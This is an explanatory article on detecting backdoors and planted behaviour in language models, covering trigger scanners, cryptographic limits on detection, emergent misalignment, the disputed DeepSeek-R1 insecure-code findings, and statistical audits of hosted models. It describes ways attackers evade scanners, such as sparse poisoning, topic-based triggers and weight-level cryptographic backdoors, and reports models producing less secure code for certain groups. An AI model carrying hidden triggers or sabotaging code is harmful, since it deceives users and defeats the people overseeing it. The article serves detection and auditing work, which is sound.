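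The final test also compares the suspect model with its own untriggered behaviour, because there is no clean copy. In an early version of the insecure-code experiment, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time without any trigger. The scanner's rule requires a string to double the untriggered rate, which is impossible at 70%, so it could never have flagged these models. The final experiment used different training data, partly for this reason, but a badly behaved model on a hub could present the same problem.

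The test models may also have been unusually easy to scan. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so a real attacker could mix a few poisoned examples into a much larger dataset. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses, so that part of the trigger alone no longer activates the backdoor.

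The method works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a model whose trigger was a user writing obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and did not run the rest of the scanner. Still, a trigger that consists of a subject and a tone has no fixed string for a scanner to extract.

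The scanner needs the model files, and Microsoft warns that it may also miss triggers meant for fingerprinting. In fingerprinting, a developer trains a secret phrase and response into a model to recognize copies of it later. These triggers are technically backdoors, but the developer has authorized them.

### A detector that does not look for triggers

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, take a different approach with DFBScanner, a detector for image classifiers. It reads only the weights of the last layer, which calculates a score for each label:

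*z* = *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*

Here *f*(*x*) is the earlier layers' description of the image, and *w* and *b* are the weights and constant for that label. The model outputs the label with the highest score. A backdoor has to give the target label the highest score whenever the trigger appears, and training the model to do this usually leaves that label with unusual values of *w* or *b*.

The traces differ between models. In some, the target label's average weight was much higher than that of other labels. In others, its constant was the largest, or only the tail of its weights was unusual. DFBScanner therefore combines several such measures and compares the result with the pattern in clean models.

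DFBScanner detected 97.17% of a collection of more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger, and its false positive rate was 0.95%. It scanned each model in about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse would need more than eight days to scan a classifier with 250 labels.

DFBScanner doesn't need to recover a trigger, so it can detect backdoors whose triggers are nearly invisible changes to the whole image. But unlike Microsoft's scanner, which provides a string that anyone can try when it raises an alarm, DFBScanner identifies only a suspicious label and gives the checker no input to test.

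Yu and colleagues tested only image classifiers. A language model's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code need not favour any one token, so a method that looks for a single favoured label would have little to detect.

### What an alarm or a clean scan means

An alarm from a trigger search shows that a particular string has unusual control over the model's outputs, which the checker can confirm by trying the string on new prompts. But the alarm isn't proof that anyone planted the string, because ordinary training can also produce strings with strange effects.

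A recovered string that triggers the backdoor may not be the trigger the attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also caused backdoored models to give harmful replies. One of the strings that Microsoft's scanner recovered from a Llama model, "|How does the e", worked every time, although it shared little more than a vertical bar with the original trigger. Blocking a recovered string may therefore leave the real trigger working. The string is also weak evidence of who planted the backdoor, since the attacker may never have used it.

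A clean scan means the method found no backdoor of the kinds it tests for. It is more reassuring if those kinds include most of the plausible backdoors. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If the scanner can't detect half of all likely backdoors and catches 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 6%.

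### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners could detect more types of backdoor, but cryptography limits what scanners can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company is dishonest and wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves two separate results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

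The first covers a bank that can only run the classifier. The company adds a digital signature check to the classifier. When the small details of an application encode a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the secret key, the bank will practically never find a valid signature by testing.

Even if the bank could also query the original classifier, it couldn't feasibly find an application on which the two give different answers. Seeing some of the company's altered applications wouldn't help the bank make new ones. This black-box result holds for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't cover a bank that reads the model's files, where the added signature check might be visible.

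The second result applies to a bank that has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of model. One, random Fourier features, takes many random measurements of each input and learns only how much weight to give each one. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units.

In both, the company follows the training method exactly and uses the correct data. It cheats only in choosing the random numbers, which contain a hidden pattern that works as the backdoor. Even if the bank inspects everything, including those numbers, it has no efficient way to tell the model from one trained honestly.

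This white-box result depends on stronger assumptions. For the first kind of model, it requires that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. For the second, it requires that there is no efficient way to find a hidden cluster in a random network. Cryptographers widely believe the lattice problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
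|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Answers to any queries | The full model, its training data and its random numbers |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features; random networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker does | Adds a signature check to the finished model | Chooses the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures | Hardness of lattice problems or of finding a planted cluster |

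Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the tester has the weights, their proof covers only the two kinds of model in the table.

### Defending without detection

A customer might be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways in the same paper. First, the trainer could prove that it followed the agreed method with random numbers from an independent source. This would prevent the white-box attack, but the proof takes much more computing than the training itself, and the customer must have specified the method in advance. Second, the customer could train the model a little further, but signature-based backdoors can survive this. Third, the customer could add random noise to each input to destroy the attacker's small changes. This works only if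 the customer knows roughly how large the changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan around it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defence uses known relations between correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the customer knows only that the answers are proportional to the inputs. An attacker has made the model give a wrong answer for 7. Instead of asking about 7, the customer picks a random number such as 20 and asks about 27 and 20. The model answers 81 and 60, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the input that would trigger the backdoor.

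The defence only queries the model and depends on the task rather than the model, so an attacker can't evade it by building the model differently. But it requires a task where the right response to one prompt can be worked out from the model's responses to random other prompts, which can't be done for "write a poem about joy".

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives. In this setting, the attacker chooses a function from a known class, such as all programs up to a certain size, and must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender sees the function and must flag the triggered input.

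Whether a defender can protect a function from backdoors depends on how hard functions of its class are to learn from examples. Defending is exactly as hard as learning when computing time is unlimited, but strictly easier when it is limited, so a defender with limited time can sometimes protect a function that nobody could learn efficiently. However, defence becomes impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, or rewriting a program so that it gives the same results but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. An attacker can then hide the backdoor inside the rewritten program.

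### What the theorems mean for language models

These impossibility results assume an attacker who can choose the model's function, its weights or the random numbers in its training. Most backdoors in research on language models come from poisoned training data, which gives the attacker less control. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that cryptography can't protect such a backdoor if the rule for activating it enters the model only through the labels on its training examples.

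To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains a model on examples with and without the trigger. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule that separates the two kinds of example. A defender with the model files and equally many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker could not plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

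Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. The attacker's models recognized new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a calculation like those used in cryptography, with 16 secret numbers. Both sets of models then did no better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

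However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to propose inputs and recorded which of them set off the backdoor. This gave good enough examples when the trigger required up to eight separate strings to appear together, but most attempts failed with ten. The tool also started with the planted reply, which a checker usually won't have. Kaneko's result removes one theoretical obstacle to trigger search but leaves the practical problem that Microsoft's scanner tries to solve by extracting memorized text.

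The white-box theorem doesn't show that undetectable backdoors exist in today's language models, which have many layers and are trained by adjusting nearly all their weights. It also doesn't show that a scanner would miss the backdoors attackers are likely to use. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests.

An attacker who publishes a model can also edit its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Kaneko points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that even a defender with full access to the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor. This is weaker than being undetectable, because someone might still notice the unusual weights. But Microsoft's scanner would probably miss such a backdoor, because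 the attacker never trained the model on poisoned examples, so it has none to reproduce.

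## Telling planted behaviour from accidental behaviour

When a trigger search or an ordinary test finds a phrase that reliably changes a model's behaviour, an investigator has to consider how the effect could have arisen by accident before concluding that somebody planted it.

### Shortcuts in clean models

A model learns patterns that help it answer correctly on its training data, even when they have no real connection to the task. If most training photographs of herons show reeds in the background, an image classifier may learn to label any picture with reeds "heron". Anyone can then get that label by pasting reeds into another picture.

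*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that "natural backdoors" are widespread in models that nobody had poisoned. The researchers judged them as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can build a working trigger without access to the model's training. Defences designed for planted backdoors, including scanners and the removal of suspicious neurons, were largely ineffective against them.

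If a shortcut came from the data, other models trained on the same data should tend to have it too, so an investigator can test those models for it.

### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tested whether harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models responded less safely to harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. Badly chosen training settings could also cause safety failures that the person fine-tuning the model did not intend.

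GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safety on some kinds of harmful request than on others. The researchers suspect that its original safety training had covered some subjects better. Someone who saw only the finished model could suspect targeted sabotage if it had stopped refusing harmful requests on one subject but still refused them on the rest.

Harmless-looking training data doesn't prove that the publisher's purpose was harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies training sets in which every answer is benign, so a reviewer searching for harmful answers would find none. The instructions, however, are worded so that the model initially tends to refuse them. Training teaches the model to answer where it used to refuse, and the paper examines when this change carries over to harmful requests.

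### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data. The share of its answers graded as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. An investigator who didn't know about the financial data might conclude that somebody had trained the model to be malicious.

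Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and found it consistently in only two of 12 open models when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The misbehaviour appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. An investigator who attributes a model's misbehaviour to emergent misalignment should therefore show that the model is prone to it.

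The pattern of misbehaviour may help distinguish the two. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning varies a great deal between questions, and that a model's internal responses before the fine-tuning could partly predict which answers would go wrong. An attacker who picks an arbitrary trigger phrase has no reason to make the misbehaviour follow that pattern.

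*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also offers a way to isolate the effect. It measures how much eight kinds of misbehaviour change between the base model and the fine-tuned model, and pairs each harmful training set with a similar benign one. The fine-tuned model's score alone would mix faults the base model already had, behaviour the training taught directly, and behaviour that spread to other subjects.

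### The DeepSeek-R1 code case

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) started a dispute about a behaviour of this kind. The US security company reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

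CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and added a short description of the customer to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. One description was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". Each model answered every task five times with each of 121 variants of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model graded the security of each answer. Checked against a human's grades for 85 of the answers, the AI grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

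R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description of the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and Uyghurs, but doesn't give the rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking result.

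Each variant received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 for the baseline. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a simple test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, we should expect about four such gaps by chance, half of them towards worse code. CrowdStrike doesn't describe any correction for making many comparisons. Its broader result for all mentions of Tibet could be much stronger, since it would draw on many variants, but readers can't check it without the rates.

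The example also changes both the type of system and the region named. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* relays the Washington Post's earlier account of CrowdStrike's research, which put the rate for industrial control systems at 22.8% when no group or region was named. If both figures come from the same tests, the type of system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for only 4.4. With 250 answers on each side, a gap of 4.4 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The published rate rose most for the Islamic State, to 42.1%.

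R1 also refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong. In some of these cases it planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then declined to help. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the model's weights, because no outside filter was present. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, claims in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the reasoning ended, and treats this as evidence of bias. It appears to have confused the insecure code with the refusals, since CrowdStrike described that pattern only for refusals.

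CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content, and that the model then came to associate certain groups with negative qualities in general. On this account, the insecure code was a form of emergent misalignment, an accidental side effect of deliberate political training.

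The Washington Post's report included two other explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging code under government orders, or the training data might contain worse code from places such as Tibet. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek had not answered the Post's request for comment.

All these explanations predict more flaws when a prompt mentions Tibet, so the higher rate can't show which is right, but their predictions differ for other tests. If R1 has negative associations with a group, its medical or legal advice to that group should also be worse. If poor regional code is the cause, other regions with little published code should have the same effect, while a movement with no region of its own should have less of one. Sabotage meant to let an attacker in would need code that runs, but one of CrowdStrike's main examples of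 bad code for Tibet was not valid PHP, the language requested.

The researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the finding and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* compared two of the reported triggers with a control phrase on 20 tasks, taking five answers to each, and found no noticeable difference. Simpler yes-or-no grading didn't change this, and neither did testing on 282 security problems graded by conventional code-analysis software.

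This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, a real increase from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The version closest to CrowdStrike's also had a very different baseline. The grader marked about 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledges having no security background and notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

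### Controls that separate the explanations

The effect may be due to chance or an accident of training, or somebody may have planted it. An investigator can better distinguish these explanations by choosing tests whose results would differ depending on which one is true.

| Control | If it is chance | If it is an accident of training | If somebody planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched placebo phrases | Placebos vary as much as the suspect phrase | Phrases with similar associations have similar effects | Only the chosen phrase or subject has the effect |
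| Paraphrases | The effect comes and goes | The effect usually follows the meaning | A fixed phrase stops working when reworded; a chosen subject still works |
| Base model and siblings | No consistent pattern | Models with the same data or training often share it | It starts with one version and may pass to its descendants |
| More samples, with correction for many comparisons | The effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
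| Training data and build records | Nothing relevant | Uneven data or an ordinary training step explains it | Examples pair the condition with the behaviour, or a step has no legitimate explanation |

A placebo phrase should match the suspect phrase in everything except the property under suspicion. For "based in Tibet", it might name another mountainous region that is not politically sensitive in China. Testers need several placebos because results also vary between harmless phrases. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with different descriptions of the user and checked the resulting code with an automated scanner. The neutral description produced 48 security issues and the others produced between 34 and 71, with no systematic pattern, so reporting only the highest count would have suggested a 48% increase.

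*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a mostly Western group of models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and, as a placebo, 100 questions about sensitive US politics. R1's answers differed from the group's only on the Chinese topics. This helps to show that DeepSeek's political training had an effect, but it doesn't show that the training affected code. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ from the group even on the Chinese topics, so an investigator needs to know which copy produced each result.

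*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study of newer models by the US government contractor Booz Allen, used a similar control. It paired requests for US government tools aimed at China with equivalent requests aimed at Russia. The study reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases, although the highest average refusal rate in its own chart is 80%.

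The same study found 130%, 20% and 5% more vulnerabilities in code from three of four Chinese models when the user appeared to work for a US federal agency. The two smaller increases would not stand out among the placebo results for GPT-OSS-120B. The 130% increase is harder to dismiss, but Booz Allen found no backdoors in the generated code. The study doesn't independently confirm CrowdStrike's result, because it tested different models, used a different main trigger and borrowed CrowdStrike's prompt format.

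Paraphrases show whether the model reacts to the exact words or to their meaning. A trigger tied to an exact string should stop working when a tester replaces it with a synonym, while a learned bias against a group should survive translation into another language. Small spelling changes are less useful, because Microsoft found that corrupted versions of a planted trigger often still work. An attacker can also choose a subject as the trigger, and paraphrases will then activate it just as they would an accidental association.

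*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows how wording can mislead a tester. The researchers assigned language models different genders, countries and occupations, then measured how the resulting code varied across 30.73 million answers. Gender appeared to affect the structure of the code in seven of 14 combinations of model and test set. When the researchers grouped the same answers by the noun in the prompt instead, they found effects in six. They could not separate the meaning of the gender labels from the wording around them.

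Their method for ruling out chance would also work for a suspected trigger. They measured how much the average result varied between labels, then shuffled the results among the labels within each programming task and measured again, repeating this 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the difficulty of the tasks and the number of answers per label the same but breaks any connection between label and result. If the average result varies no more between labels before shuffling than after, there is no evidence that the labels matter.

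Before this check, country seemed to have the largest effect in 12 of the 14 combinations. Each country had fewer answers than each occupation or gender, so its average was noisier. The check showed that the typical variation between countries was exactly what shuffling produced. Occupation had a real effect in ten combinations, but it was tiny, and the highest-scoring occupations differed between models.

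Eren and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests they ran. With 120 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about six will look significant even if no phrase has any effect. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter threshold for the smallest ones, so that on average only a small share of the reported findings are false positives. A tester can also use the first round only to pick suspicious phrases, then retest them on new tasks. Larger samples help rule out chance, but they cannot distinguish a planted effect from an accidental one.

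Comparing related models can show when a behaviour began. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored its answers in similar ways, but much less often. Some of the behaviour therefore existed before R1, and R1's later training probably strengthened it. An investigator could also run CrowdStrike's coding tasks on V3.

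CrowdStrike tested one related model, a smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers, and often found even stronger effects than in R1. This is some evidence against a narrow planted trigger, which would be unlikely to pass to the smaller model unless the trigger appeared in those answers. A general attitude could pass to it through many ordinary answers. But the result doesn't rule out that someone deliberately gave R1 that attitude.

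Training data and build records can provide the most direct evidence, if the publisher releases them. Researchers traced the unusual specialities of the open model OLMo to ordinary conversations in its published training data. For R1, CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause of the model's behaviour. An investigator with R1's data could look for examples that pair insecure code with particular groups, then train a smaller model without them to see whether the effect disappears. Finding such examples would still not show whether somebody wrote them to plant the behaviour or collected them by accident.

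### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. If a finding is 20 times as likely when someone planted a behaviour as when nobody did, its likelihood ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means the finding favours neither explanation. An investigator combines independent findings by multiplying the prior odds by each ratio.

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted behaviour, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. An investigator has three independent findings, with illustrative ratios of 20, 5 and 3:

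(1/999) × 20 × 5 × 3 = 300/999

The first finding raises the probability that the behaviour was planted to about 2%, and the second raises it further to about 9%. With the third, the odds are 300 to 999, a probability of 300/1,299, or about 23%. Together the findings multiply the odds of planting by 300, but an accident is still more likely because planted behaviour was so rare to begin with.

Real findings are rarely independent. Suppose the first is that a strange phrase changes the model's behaviour, the second is that placebo phrases don't, and the third is that the declared base doesn't react to the phrase. An accidental shortcut picked up during fine-tuning would produce all three, so the second and third are much less informative once the investigator knows about the first. If their ratios fall to 1.5 and 1.2, the combined ratio is 36 instead of 300, and the probability is about 3.5%.

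Findings from different experiments can also share a mistake. If an AI grader has learned a bias against a group and scores code written for that group more harshly, every experiment that uses the grader will exaggerate the effect, so a second experiment should use conventional code-analysis software instead.

In the DeepSeek case, a higher rate of flaws for Tibet is about as likely under CrowdStrike's accidental explanation as under sabotage, so its likelihood ratio for intent is close to 1. The failed replication is evidence about a separate question, whether the effect exists. A test of that size would miss a real effect about 72% of the time, and would find nothing about 95% of the time if there were no effect. The ratio is about 0.76, so the failure should lower the odds that the effect is real by only about a quarter.

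### What a user needs to know before acting

Whether a model's behaviour is harmful, whether it was planted, and who planted it are separate questions, though people who argue about such cases often treat them as one. A user deciding whether to run the model needs to answer only the first, for their intended task and settings. Code that exposes customers' passwords is equally dangerous whether it comes from sabotage or poor training data. The user can stop using the model or restrict it to safer tasks before knowing the cause.

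Whether somebody planted the behaviour matters more when the user wants to repair the model. If the behaviour is accidental, retraining on better data and repeating the tests may be enough. An attacker who planted one behaviour may have planted others, so removing the known one does not make the model trustworthy. The user should instead replace the model with a copy from a source they trust. Replacing the model is also safer if the cause remains uncertain.

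Who planted a behaviour matters for accusations, legal action and policies aimed at a particular publisher. FDD, for example, wants Congress to ban Chinese models from critical infrastructure and government devices. Behavioural tests can reveal a risk that might justify such a ban, but they can't identify who is responsible. Vulnerability programmes have their own ways of recording cases where the harm is clear but the intent isn't.

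In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code even with no mention of Tibet or Falun Gong. This baseline may be the most useful number for a company using the model to write software, because it means the company would need to review the model's code anyway.

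## Checking a hosted model through its outputs

Most of the checks described so far require the model's files. Someone who pays a hosting company for access to a model sees only its answers, and two companies that claim to host the same model may return different answers. The user can compare the answers with those of a trusted copy, but first has to know how much answers vary without tampering.

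### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. For a token with score *z*ᵢ, the probability is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which users can often set. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and a 99.995% chance at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers.

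A hosted model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 and then adding another 4 would leave 1,230, but adding the two 4s together first would give 1,240. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the software can group the additions differently when the batch size changes, so one user's result can depend on how busy the server is.

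These tiny rounding errors can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

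Other differences come from changes to the service. A host may run the model at lower precision to save money, which can alter its behaviour considerably. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists several other causes. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, ran with altered system prompts on three occasions because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded the answers to as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

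Users would see a model answer differently from the day before whether a rogue employee had changed its system prompt, which comes close to tampering, or the provider had released a bad update, which doesn't.

### A test for two sets of answers

Since single answers vary, a tester has to compare many. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two sets of results come from the same source. It has five steps:

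1. Send each of 20 to 25 prompts about ten times to a trusted copy of the model and ten times to the API, with the same settings.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs from the trusted copy (*A*), pairs from the API (*B*), and pairs with one answer from each (*C*). The distance between the two sets is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
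4. Shuffle the labels "trusted" and "API" among the answers and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. If there are *s* of them, the p-value is (1 + *s*)/1,000.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 20 positions on average, two from the API agree at 24, and one from each agree at 15. The distance is 20 + 24 − (2 × 15) = 14. If the API ran the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero. Shuffling the labels would often give a distance as large as the real one, because the labels would be meaningless. If only four of the 999 shuffles reach 14, the p-value is 0.005, and the tester can reject the assumption that both sets come from the same source.

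Users don't need to know the right answers, so they can run the test on prompts from their own work. For an open model, they can run the developer's published weights as the trusted reference. For a closed model, they have to use the developer's own API or earlier answers from the same service as the reference. Earlier answers can only reveal changes made since users collected them.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. It detected quantized and watermarked copies at a median rate of 77.4% across the alterations. A watermark here is a hidden statistical pattern that a host adds to text to recognize it later. When a model had been fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit copies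 from 32-bit ones.

### Results on commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a company's hosted version of one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They flagged 11, while 31 faithful endpoints would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average at the 1% significance level they used. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

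Every endpoint from Perplexity failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different company's model. But the sample answers suggest its output was simply less varied than the original's. A host that ignored the requested temperature could produce this pattern while running the right weights.

Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together quantized its models. Together nevertheless passed every test, so a pass doesn't show that a host runs the original weights unmodified. (Liang co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.)

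A failed test doesn't show that the service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' outputs was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (*R*² = 0.39).

### Why a difference does not show malice

Unofficial resellers have more to gain from swapping models than established hosts do. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 where the developer doesn't offer it, usually at a lower price. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services.

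In their main test, Zhang and colleagues compared each endpoint's answers with those of known models and picked the closest match. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match wasn't the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two others, sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which doesn't look like an attempt to sell a worse model. The researchers call a mismatch between the advertised model and the evidence a "deceptive model claim", but specify that it doesn't establish what the seller intended.

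The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to interpret. The official version answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the three resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. Yet the identity check matched all three most closely to the correct model, so a hospital that relied only on that check would have accepted them. Model Equality Testing also found no difference on a set of competition maths problems. The resellers may have run the right model with a setting that harmed its performance, but the answers aren't enough to confirm this.

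The choice of prompts also affected the results of Model Equality Testing, which rejected 11 of the 24 endpoints on the maths problems and 16 on a set of science questions.

To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that ran the advertised model and three that substituted another. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the advertised model 4.67% of the time and missed substitutions 18.67% of the time. It was therefore about 17 times as likely to flag a substituted model as the advertised one (81.33/4.67). But the endpoints running the advertised model had no added system prompts or faulty settings, which can also cause flags on real services. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate substitution than of some difference from the advertised model, which is what the ratio of 17 measures.

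### Monitoring a service over time

A service can change after it passes a test, and repeating the full test every hour is expensive. Some APIs make repeated checks cheaper by returning the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The text shows only which token the software picked, while the log probabilities also show how likely the other top tokens were.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" to the model, request a single token in reply, and repeat this ten times. They average each token's log probability and compare the averages with those from an earlier period:

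*S* = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

If the average log probabilities of two tokens move from −0.5 and −1.2 to −0.7 and −1.1, *S* is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. Shuffling the labels "earlier" and "later" gives a p-value as before. The method needs averages because log probabilities also fluctuate from one request to the next.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The alterations ranged from a single fine-tuning step to the removal of all the weights. AUROC here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one.

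| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

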